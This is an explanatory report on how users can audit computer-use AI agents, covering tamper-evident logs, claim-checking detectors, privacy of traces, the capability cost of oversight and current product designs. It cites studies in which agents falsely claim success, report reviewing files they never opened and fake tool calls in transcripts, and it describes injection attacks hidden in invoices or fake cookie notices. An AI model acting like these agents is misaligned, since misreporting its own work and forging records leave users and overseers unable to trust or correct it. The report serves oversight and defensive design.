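| Recorded events | Message to Hartwell accepted at 10:42 | Events may be missing, or hard to interpret |

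### Reports of work that agents did not do

The agent's closing message is the easiest part of the record to read, but it is a poor guide to whether a task has failed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a computer-use agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The agent failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those it ended by claiming success. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent could have declared failure at any point, but it never did so in about 9,100 model calls.

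A separate check before the work began had correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks, but the system did not report failure after it started a task. It completed 290 tasks, so most of its success claims were true, but about one in five was false.

An agent that wrongly reports success may be mistaken, but a claim to have read a file it never opened is harder to explain as a mistake. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review folders of documents or code. The material was short enough for every model to process. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the model.

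In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Its final report then did one of the following:

| What the report did about the unopened files | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Every model misled the user in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

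These rates come from five long, demanding jobs, which the researchers designed partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates should not be applied to every task. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this explanation.

False or unsupported claims are also common in ordinary programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 reports had more than one. The count includes claims that went beyond the available evidence, so some may have been true.

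Unfaithful reports often included genuine work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A user who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong. When users challenged a false claim and the agent admitted it, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes).

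### What stated reasoning can add

The reasoning sometimes contains a warning that the final report omits. In one failed desktop task, the model wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," but then marked the task as done.

Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles" and found them in 83% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave such phrases more chances to appear. Such a phrase is a good reason to check the result, but it does not show that the task failed.

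The reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistake, such as taking Hartwell's address for Hartley's. Earlier research cited by Smyth and colleagues found that models' written reasoning can omit what led to an answer. Developers now treat stated reasoning as insufficient on its own, and OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond it in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the action the model proposed and the action the software carried out, but leaves out the model's reasoning entirely. It does so because the form of the reasoning varies between models, the reasoning can contain private material, and a model's provider may forbid customers to store it.

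### Events recorded outside the agent

A mail server's record is better evidence of what happened than the agent's own report. If the agent emails Hartwell while believing it is writing to Hartley, the server records Hartwell as the recipient. But the server's record can still be incomplete or misleading.

A log of clicks may contain only screen positions. Chen and colleagues call a click "weakly semantic", meaning it reveals little about its purpose. "Clicked at 812, 440" could mean sending an email or closing a window. A recorded event can also be genuine but irrelevant to what the agent claims. One coding agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported that its new version was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for the previous version.

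If the agent works under the bookkeeper's own account, the computer's log may not distinguish its actions from hers. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview in which agents have a separate account on the device. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), administrators will be able to use ordinary event-log tools to observe what agents do under these accounts. That would help show whether she or the agent moved a file, but if the agent signed in to her mail as her, the mail service's record would still show a single user.

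It also matters whether the agent can alter the record, because a transcript that the agent can fake is no more independent than its closing message. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

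One remedy is to compare records kept by different systems. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrate this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment before its agent sends it outside the firm. The agent logs its actions, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. An auditor then examines three emails:

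- For one email, the server recorded an approval and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later. The recipient and attachment matched, so the email followed the policy.
- For another, the agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log contained no approval. This email broke the policy.
- For the last, the server's log for that hour had been lost, so the auditor could not tell.

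The one violation disproves the claim that a person approved every such email. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need a complete record of the emails and evidence that each one followed the policy. The bookkeeper can do a simpler check by comparing her agent's log with her mail provider's list of sent messages. If the log lists 12 reminders and the provider lists 13 messages, she knows one is missing from the log.

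### How a log can reveal later changes

The bookkeeper may also need to know whether anyone has changed the log since the agent finished. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash.

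Each entry in the log stores the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates each entry's hash in this way:

**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, xᵢ)**

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, xᵢ is its contents and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Three entries from the invoice task might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

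| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, searched the client list for "Hart" | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10:42, sent a reminder to Hartwell Ltd | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | 10:43, marked Hartley Ltd as reminded | b27c | 51de |

Suppose someone later changes "Hartwell" to "Hartley" in entry 2 to hide the mistake. When the bookkeeper's software recalculates that entry's hash, it gets 8d04 instead of b27c. The person could replace the stored hash with 8d04, but entry 3 would still contain b27c as the previous hash. Replacing it there too would change entry 3's own hash, which was 51de.

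Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onward, and the new chain would be consistent. The bookkeeper could detect this only if she had a copy of the final hash, 51de, where that person could not change it, such as on her phone. She could also use that copy to tell if someone had deleted the last entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. This is useful when two companies in a dispute have not agreed on who should keep the evidence, but the bookkeeper hardly needs it. In tests with artificial workloads, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Logging the 150 actions in the invoice task would therefore take less than a hundredth of a second and about 77 kilobytes, not counting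 screenshots.

An intact chain cannot show that the agent logged everything. If the agent sent a thirteenth email through a script that the logging software did not monitor, the three entries above would still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They also warn that an attacker who takes over the computer can write false new entries, although the chain still protects the older ones if a copy of an earlier hash is stored safely elsewhere.

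The chain also cannot show that an action was right. Entry 2 is an accurate record of an email to the wrong client. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* includes a tamper-evident log among its principles for agents on Windows. Such a log would make a mistake harder to hide later, but the bookkeeper would still have to recognize it.

### Checking the agent's claims against the trace

Software can help by comparing what the agent said with what it did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a work report and look for supporting evidence in the agent's records. They gave it a list of common problems to check for, such as claiming a whole job is finished when one part is missing.

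They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already judged. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in a report without telling it what to look for, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These results are for programming, where records of commands and file changes are unusually detailed.

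*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that every agent would have to go through to reach the model, tools and stored memory. The layer would record each tool call with its details, time and result, then sign the record with a secret key that the agent cannot read. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the layer had signed the record and that nobody had changed it since.

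After the task, AgentKernel would compare the trace with the agent's stated plan. It would flag steps that were missing, added or out of order, and any action the agent reported that was not in the trace. If the bookkeeper's agent planned to file 40 invoices and the trace contained only 39 moves, she would learn about the missing one even if the agent reported success.

This comparison would catch the misdirected reminder only if the plan contained Hartley's correct address. If the agent had already chosen Hartwell's address when it wrote the plan, the plan and the trace would match. Like any audit, the comparison also comes too late to stop the email.

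Zou and colleagues say that tests of AgentKernel's speed and security are still to come, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. They compare its features with those of six other systems, using public documentation and their own ratings. The design assumes that the agent cannot bypass the security layer. One of its main controls depends on a Linux feature with limited support on Windows and macOS, which many office workers use.

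The proposal's strongest part is that the agent cannot write or sign its own record. Yang and colleagues' detector is better evidence that comparing claims with a trace can work, but its result is only as reliable as the trace.

### What the record exposes

A more complete record also reveals more about the people in it. A screenshot of the bookkeeper's mail program could include the subject lines of a dozen unrelated messages. If the agent takes a screenshot at each of its 150 steps, the trace shows her business in detail. Keystroke records can contain a password even when the screen shows only dots. The accessibility tree can contain text that she has scrolled out of view.

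Much of this information belongs to other people. Hartley did not agree to have its debts stored in an agent's log, and may not know that the bookkeeper uses an agent. Someone who steals the log might learn more from it than from any single invoice. The bookkeeper can reduce this risk by keeping the log on her own computer, redacting it, deleting it sooner or recording less.

Local storage keeps the saved trace off a company's servers. But if the agent's model runs on those servers, the agent still has to send its screenshots there. Other programs on the computer may also be able to read the trace.

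Microsoft had this problem with Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024 that regularly takes screenshots and makes their contents searchable. The screenshots stayed on the user's computer, but security researchers showed that other software could extract the stored text. Microsoft postponed the release. When it launched Recall more widely in April 2025, the feature was optional. It also encrypted the screenshots and required users to confirm their identity before viewing them.

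Recall recorded a person's general use of the computer, while an agent's trace can be limited to its own tasks. But if the agent can open its old traces, an instruction hidden in an invoice might cause it to send them to an attacker. The agent should therefore be able to add to its traces but not read them.

**Redaction** removes sensitive details before the software saves an entry. It works best when the software can identify a field as containing a password or card number, but it can easily miss a password in an ordinary note. Redaction can also destroy evidence the user needs. If the software blurred all client names, the bookkeeper could no longer see that the agent had confused Hartley with Hartwell.

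**Short retention** limits how much a thief could find, but a client may not complain until after the record is gone. The bookkeeper could delete the contents of old entries and keep the chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after a set period and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks because the hashes do not depend on the encrypted copy. It can prove that the software allowed or refused an action, but nobody can recover the erased details.

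Even a hash can reveal the original data if that data is easy to guess. If an entry contains only the plain hash of a client's name, someone with a list of the bookkeeper's clients could hash every name and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the name before hashing prevents this.

**Recording only events** avoids storing everything else on the screen. An entry might contain the time, the action, the recipient and a link to the message. The bookkeeper's "sent" folder already contains all 12 reminders, so there is no need to copy them into the log. She may still need to know why the agent chose Hartwell's address, which the event alone does not explain. The software could also save the search for "Hart" and the two names it returned, without a screenshot of the whole client list.

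When contents are necessary, the software can encrypt each event with its own key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive only those three keys. The bookkeeper could show Hartley what happened to its reminder without revealing the other clients' debts. But this protection depends on who controls the keys, because anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch of events could read all of them.

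For the invoice task, a text record of events is a better default than continuous screenshots. A blind bookkeeper could also read it with her screen reader, but she would need another AI model to describe a screenshot. The software could save a screenshot when it cannot identify the control it is about to click, then delete the image once she has checked the result.

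## How much capability does auditability cost?

Recording the invoice task as text would take a computer less than a hundredth of a second, so keeping a log barely slows an agent. Changing how the agent works to get a clearer record or closer control has a larger effect. A designer might have the agent use named commands instead of clicks, wait for approval, follow a fixed plan, or work alone on a job that several agents could share. Each of these choices could make it slower or less successful.

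### Clicking on the screen or calling a command

An agent can send a reminder by clicking through the mail program, or it can call a command from the program's application programming interface (API), the set of commands it offers to other software. A log of the clicks might contain "click at 812, 440", while a log of the command might contain "send_email, to: Hartwell Ltd, subject: Invoice 217 overdue", which the bookkeeper could check without a screenshot. Commands should also be faster, because one call can replace a series of menus and clicks, as *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) explains.

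*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting states and final checks. One kind could only look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. The other had to make its changes through a ready-made library of commands for each application, and was told not to edit the files directly.

| Model | Success, screen | Success, commands | Time per task, screen | Time per task, commands |
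|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 seconds | 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 seconds |

With each of the three models that worked both ways, the agent finished sooner when it used commands but completed at most about half as many tasks. Some of the time saved may come from attempts that failed early.

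Most of the failures came from flaws in the command library. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. The researchers examined 80 failures by the GPT-5.5 agent and attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or did not work as described. After they repaired the library, success with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Because they used the final checks to decide what to repair, the 69.3% is an upper limit on what a better library could achieve.

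The screen-based agent failed for different reasons. In 61.3% of a similar sample, it got the procedure wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation. In the rest, it could not find the right control.

Other comparisons also depend on which commands are available. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), an agent with a package of commands made for PowerPoint files completed 62% of tasks, while screen-based agents completed 39% to 45%. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks that the researchers had chosen to suit commands. It reports that agents using typed commands led screen-based agents by 27 to 47 percentage points and took roughly half as many steps.

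*MCPWorld* (2025) also tested an agent that could use both the screen and commands. The agent completed 75.12% of tasks, compared with 70.65% using the screen alone and 53.23% using commands alone. However, adding commands lowered success on tasks of five to ten steps.

An agent can succeed about as often with a screen as with text commands when both offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or text commands for four kinds of task. The results differed by at most four percentage points, and the model did better with the screen on two of the four. The tasks involved moving through simulated buildings and marking objects in images, so they are only indirect evidence about office work. Speed may still differ when success is similar. *cua-speedrun* (2026) identifies speed and cost as a key barrier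 to wider use, although agents now outperform people on many standard tests.

These results support the claim that structured actions make an agent both more reliable and easier to audit, but only when the commands cover the task. When they don't, an agent restricted to commands still leaves a clear record but cannot finish the task.

Commands also vary in how clear a record they leave. A named command with a recipient and a subject is clearer than a click. A script the agent writes can be harder to understand than either, because the bookkeeper would have to read the code or compare her files from before and after it ran. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can use the command line to solve many tasks designed for the screen, so she may get a script even for a job she would have done with the mouse.

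Even a clear command can be misleading. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, some commands behaved differently from their documentation, so a reliable log should record the result as well as the call. Chen and colleagues also warned that a mistaken command can do more damage than a mistaken click.

The best compromise is to use named commands where they are adequate and the screen elsewhere. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes such an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends the same order, with one set of rules and one record of provenance for both routes. Without shared rules, software might require the bookkeeper's approval for every "send_email" command but let the agent click "Send" without it.

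### The cost of approvals and screenshots

Suppose the bookkeeper needs six seconds to read and answer a permission prompt. Approving all 150 actions would take her 15 minutes, while approving only the 12 emails would take 72 seconds. If she used a screen reader and needed 20 seconds per prompt, the totals would be 50 minutes and four minutes.

The software can log an action whether or not anyone approved it, so dropping the other 138 prompts would leave the task just as auditable. She would give up some control over minor steps, most of which she can easily reverse.

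The number of prompts also depends on how much each action does. If the agent moved all 40 files with one command, she could approve the move once and the emails separately. But the prompt for the move would have to list 40 files and their destinations, and checking it properly would take much longer than six seconds.

Screenshots need more storage than text, but the amount is manageable, so privacy is a better reason than storage for limiting them. If a compressed screenshot is 500 kilobytes, 150 of them take up 75 megabytes, about a thousand times as much as the text log. Ten such tasks a day for 250 working days would produce 187.5 gigabytes of images. If the bookkeeper deleted each image after 30 working days, she would store at most 22.5 gigabytes at any time.

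Saving screenshots takes little extra work when the agent already needs them to see the screen. But an agent can work faster if it takes them less often. The agent that Aggarwal and Welleck used could send up to 16 clicks and keystrokes before receiving another screenshot, so 150 actions could leave as few as ten screenshots. It might enter Hartwell's address and click "Send" in the same batch, leaving no screenshot of the finished message.

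Here, speed does reduce auditability, though the software could take an extra screenshot before each email. The software also removed the ten oldest screenshots from the model's working context whenever there were 20, so it should save its images separately.

### Planning before looking at the screen

Most computer-use agents look at the screen before choosing each action. This lets them adapt when something unexpected appears, but an instruction hidden in an invoice can also influence what they do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could commit to its whole plan before looking at the screen.

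An adaptation of CaMeL, an earlier defense for agents that work through commands, divides the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes one complete program, with branches for the situations it expects. A second model reads the screen and answers the program's queries, such as where the "Send" button is, but cannot add steps to the program.

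For the reminders, the program might first have the screen-reading model describe the screen. A further check would compare the description with a condition in the plan, such as "the mail program is open". Ordinary software would then follow the matching branch, either starting a message or opening the mail program first. A hidden instruction in an invoice to email the whole client list to a stranger could not add that email to the plan.

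The planner has to prepare for many screens it will never see, so its plans are long, averaging 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of the steps were alternatives that a given run did not use.

The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure comes from OSWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally, had solved 109 of 339 tasks that software could score. The version with a separate planner attempted those 109 tasks, with up to five tries at each:

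| Tries allowed | Tasks solved, out of 109 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 28.4% |
| 2 | 46 | 42.2% |
| 3 | 57 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 62 | 56.9% |

The bookkeeper should expect a result closer to the one in the first row. Researchers can reset a test computer after a failed attempt, but five attempts in her real mailbox could send a client five reminders. Someone also has to recognize which attempt succeeded.

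The comparison could overstate the loss because it leaves out tasks that normal Claude had failed and the new version might have solved. But the researchers had also limited normal Claude to 15 steps per task, and it solved fewer tasks than in published tests that allowed 50, so the loss could be larger compared with an agent without that limit.

Foerster and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19% for UI-TARS-1.5, a small open model, but this compares three tries under the new design with one under the old. With one try each, the model solved 60 of the 339 tasks by itself and 51 under the new design, even though the new design added a much more capable model as the planner.

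Better engineering could recover some of the lost performance. An early version solved 11 of 60 tasks in three tries. After the researchers told the planner to observe the screen, check its assumptions and then act, it solved 35. Results also varied with the planning model, from four to 12 of 17 tasks across nine models. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that models process) as the undefended agent.

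A fixed plan helps oversight because the user can inspect or approve it before the agent acts and compare the action trace with it afterwards. But the bookkeeper could not review 213 lines of code with 40 branches. She would need a short summary, which might omit the branch that caused the trouble.

Misleading content can also affect which branch the software follows. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan included handling cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement, which could lead to an attacker's website. One additional check caught versions of this attack in six of ten trials but raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. A second check caught them in five of ten trials, with false alarms on three of the 17 tasks.

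The design would not prevent the misdirected reminder either. Even if the plan were correct, to find Hartley's address and send the message, the screen-reading model could still return Hartwell's address, so she would still need to check the recipient.

### One agent or several

Several agents can finish a large task sooner than one. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager model divides a task into parts, works out which parts depend on others, and assigns them to agents that can work in parallel. The manager revises the plan as it receives new information.

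Suppose each action takes five seconds, and the invoice task consists of 120 actions for filing and 30 for the reminders. Four agents share the filing equally, and then one sends the reminders. With six seconds for each approval, the times would be:

| Arrangement | Agents' work | Approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, every action approved | 12.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
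| One agent, emails approved | 12.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 13.7 minutes |
| Four agents, every action approved | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | at least 15 minutes |
| Four agents, emails approved | 5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

If the bookkeeper approves only the emails, the extra agents more than halve the total time. If she approves everything, the prompts take her 15 minutes no matter how many agents there are. The faster the agents work, the more it matters which actions a person has to approve.

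Parallel work also makes the record harder to put together. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* points out that an agent often cannot observe the relevant state of the computer again once the subtask that produced it has ended. For example, one agent might read a client's address before another corrects it. The bookkeeper would then see the right address in the client list and not know why the reminder went to the old one.

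For the log to explain the error, each entry would need to identify the agent, its part of the task, and the version of the list it had read. These details would add little to the log's size, and software could still group the entries by client. Watching all four agents live would be much harder, and better software can help only by showing her less of what they do.

### Can a better agent make auditing unnecessary?

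These drawbacks would matter less if agents made fewer mistakes. Auditing an unreliable agent takes a lot of work because the user has to check everything, find the errors and repair them. Developers could therefore argue that they should focus on making agents more capable.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose each of the 40 invoices and 12 reminders has the same independent chance p of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is:

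**1 − (1 − p)⁵²**

The bookkeeper has a 41% chance of finding something wrong in the batch if p is 1%, and a 5% chance if p is 0.1%. At 0.1%, even a prompt before each reminder would no longer be worthwhile, given the earlier figures for her time and losses.

But she would first need to know that the agent was that reliable. To be 95% confident that it sends fewer than one reminder in 1,000 to the wrong person, she would have to check about 3,000 reminders and find no errors. At 12 reminders a month, this would take almost 21 years, and an update to the model could change the error rate at any time.

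A company could collect evidence of an agent's reliability faster from many users, but only if someone audited those users' agents. The results might also not apply to a client list with easily confused names, such as Hartley and Hartwell. So an agent's capability can reduce the need for auditing only after audits have established how reliable the agent is.

Benchmark results are not close to this standard. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* gave success rates on OSWorld of 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Both were above the reported human baseline, but each model still failed more than one task in five. Newer models are better, but their reports are still not dependable. Even the best model in Smyth and colleagues' tests misled the user in most of the runs where it had left files unopened.

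A more reliable agent changes which kind of audit is worthwhile. If checking a reminder takes six seconds and one in 20 is wrong, the bookkeeper finds an error about every two minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she finds one about every 100 minutes, and few people would stay attentive that long. She would then do better to check only a small sample and the most sensitive messages.

She would still want a complete record in case a client calls, because rare errors are harder to anticipate and someone has to be able to explain them. Greater capability is a good reason for an agent to ask for fewer approvals, but since the text log takes so little to keep, the agent should still keep as much evidence as before.

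### Which costs can engineers remove?

The most avoidable loss is the drop in success when an agent uses commands, because software makers can add missing commands and fix faulty ones. They can also make plans easier to read, take a screenshot at the right moment and label the work of parallel agents. An agent's poor performance with only a keyboard is also avoidable, since it can announce its actions to a blind user while still using the mouse.

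Some drawbacks of auditability will remain even with much better models. A person needs time to check an email before it goes out, and the agent has to wait for her answer. If she runs more agents, she has to divide the same attention among them.

Planning before reading also has a limit that better models cannot remove. If the bookkeeper asks an agent to do whatever a client requests in an email, no planner can know the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The bookkeeper has to narrow the task, approve the steps after the agent has read the email, or let the client's words influence the agent's actions.

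Some of the wider authority that commands carry is avoidable. For example, a developer could offer a command that sends reminders only to addresses the bookkeeper has approved. It would be as fast as an unrestricted command and leave just as clear a record.

For the invoice task, she would not have to give up much. The agent could use commands where they work and the screen elsewhere, log every action as text, and save one screenshot before each email. The approvals would take her 72 seconds at six seconds each, and the screenshots would take up about six megabytes at 500 kilobytes each.

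## How do current products and laws meet these needs?

In late 2026, the law does little to guarantee the bookkeeper named commands, email approvals or a text log, so whether she can have them depends mostly on which agent she uses.

### Five agents compared

Anthropic's agent works on the user's Mac or Windows PC through Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app that carries out delegated tasks. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it may use a web browser, and it clicks through desktop programs only as a last resort. Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons for this order, which should also leave a clearer record because connectors work through named commands.

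Microsoft's Copilot Actions, an experimental agent for Windows, has its own account and desktop. OpenAI's agent runs in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser launched in October 2025. Google's runs in Chrome, and Google described its safeguards in December 2025. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, runs wherever its owner installs it.

In the table, "not stated" means the maker's guide to the feature does not mention the point, and a dash means we make no claim either way.

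| | Anthropic: computer use in Cowork | Microsoft: Copilot Actions preview | OpenAI: Atlas at launch | Google: Chrome agent, 2025 design | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's desktop, with no sandbox | A separate session on the user's PC | The user's browser | The user's browser | The owner's machine |
| Default access | No program until the user approves it | Programs open to all users; six personal folders with consent | Websites, signed in or signed out; no other programs or files | Websites related to the task | Whatever the owner's account can reach, unless the owner restricts it |
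| What triggers a prompt | Using a new program or, on a Mac, the full screen | Opening the folders; some sensitive steps | Sensitive sites, such as banks | Sensitive sites, saved passwords, purchases, messages | Depends on the owner's settings |
| Takeover and stop | Stop at any point; takeover not stated | Takeover at any time; stop button not stated | Both | Both | Stop command or recognized phrase |
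| Record for the user | Not stated | Logs are a stated principle; no view for the user stated | — | A list of steps as the agent works | Transcripts saved on the machine |
| Undo | Not stated | Not stated | — | — | — |
| Screen reader support | Not stated | Not stated | — | — | — |

OpenAI and Google may have changed these designs since 2025. The limits on Atlas don't apply to OpenAI's newer agents, since the company says GPT-6 Astra can install and test software.

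Anthropic's prompts let the bookkeeper control which programs Claude may use, but once she has approved her mail program, Anthropic doesn't promise her a chance to check the name on each reminder. Claude can also open a program the user never approved. Anthropic gives the example of Claude clicking a link in an email, which may open Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening. Opening some links, such as one that confirms an order, is enough to do harm.

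Other protections have gaps too. Anthropic promises in *Use Claude Cowork safely* that Cowork will show a prompt before permanently deleting any file. But Anthropic also warns that computer use operates "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". The bookkeeper therefore can't count on that prompt if Claude deletes a file by clicking through a program.

Cowork also has a mode in which Claude reviews each action and approves the ones it considers safe. If the user has set a connector's tool to "Always allow", Cowork skips this review unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Sending an email destroys nothing, so a misdirected reminder might go out without a prompt or a review. She would do better not to set the sending tool to "Always allow", even if she trusts the connector to read her mail.

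On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and it generally waits if the user is typing. This could help a blind bookkeeper, because her screen reader's focus should stay where she left it. Anthropic describes this only for macOS and doesn't present it as an accessibility feature. It also doesn't explain how she would learn what Claude was doing in the background.

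### Work that the makers block or discourage

Anthropic restricts what Claude does when operating a computer in three ways, which differ greatly in strength. It blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency programs by default, and users can block others. It trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but says Claude may sometimes carry them out anyway. The third restriction is only strong advice not to have Claude manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, or work in programs that contain other people's personal information.

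Following that advice would rule out much of the invoice task, because the bookkeeper's mail and client list contain other people's details and the invoices show what her clients owe. The advice doesn't stop her from delegating the task, but if a reminder goes to the wrong person, she will have used the agent in a way its maker warned against.

Some of OLLA's blind participants kept banking and personal documents away from the agent, much as Anthropic recommends. This restriction is sensible while agents make so many mistakes, but it also leaves blind people without the agent's help on tasks where they might value privacy most.

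OpenAI built firmer limits into Atlas. At launch, its agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. A blind user cannot watch the screen, so this safeguard works for her only if Atlas also says aloud what the agent is about to do.

The companies also limit who can use new features. Engadget's report, *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*, describes the first release of Anthropic's computer-use feature as a research preview for two paid plans on macOS. By November 2026 the feature was in beta on Windows too, for subscribers to three individual plans. Anthropic has not opened it to Team and Enterprise plans, so firms on those plans cannot give it to their staff.

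Staged release lets a company find faults while fewer people are exposed to them. But the first users of a preview tend to be enthusiasts, and Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on a large one. A staged release would be better evidence of safety if the early users included people with large mailboxes, people with confusing client lists and people who use screen readers.

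### A separate account for the agent

Windows has the most developed design for separating an agent's work from its user's. Once an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, Windows can create an account for each agent and an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with its own desktop. The agent opens programs there while the user keeps working in her own session, and she can watch its progress and take over.

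The agent's account starts with little access to the user's personal files. Copilot Actions can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Early versions gave access to all six as soon as an administrator turned the setting on. In later preview versions, the user chooses for each agent whether Windows always allows access, asks every time, or never allows it. The agent can also use any program installed for all users of the computer.

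Microsoft describes each choice as covering all six folders together. If the bookkeeper keeps her invoices and payroll in Documents, giving the agent access to the invoices also exposes the payroll. She could instead refuse access to the six folders and share only the invoice and client folders with the agent's account, which Microsoft compares to sharing files with a relative or coworker who uses the same computer. This would keep the agent's access much closer to her scope, but she would have to set up the limits herself.

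The first goal in Microsoft's published principles for agents on Windows is that people can observe all of an agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's. Agents "must" be able to produce logs of their activities, while Windows "should" be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident log. The weaker wording for verification matters because agents often misreport their own work, so users need verification more than another account from the agent.

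Some of Microsoft's principles are hard to reconcile with its product. Microsoft wants an agent's privileges to be "granular, specific and time bound", but permanent access to six folders is none of these. It also wants users to approve every request for their data and every action. Taken literally, that would mean 150 prompts for the invoice task, and Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Copilot Actions is more selective, since Microsoft says only that it "may" ask for extra approval before sensitive steps. This interrupts the user less, but it doesn't guarantee her a preview of each email.

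The separate account, which is meant to contain the agent, also has side effects. If the user shuts down the computer during a task, Windows may warn her that someone else is still using it, because the agent counts as another person. Microsoft also found that, on some workplace computers, user profiles created for agents remained after the agents had closed.

### What Microsoft has shipped

Copilot Actions reached Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, on November 17, 2025. Microsoft called the feature's workspace "auditable" in *Copilot on Windows* (2025). The release excluded the European Economic Area, according to Windows Report's *Copilot Actions Starts Rolling Out to Windows Insiders*.

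The following June, Microsoft previewed a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list regardless of the model's output. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of container. A process container restricts a piece of running code, which suits a coding agent. A session container, which an agent needs if it clicks through a mail program, gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices.

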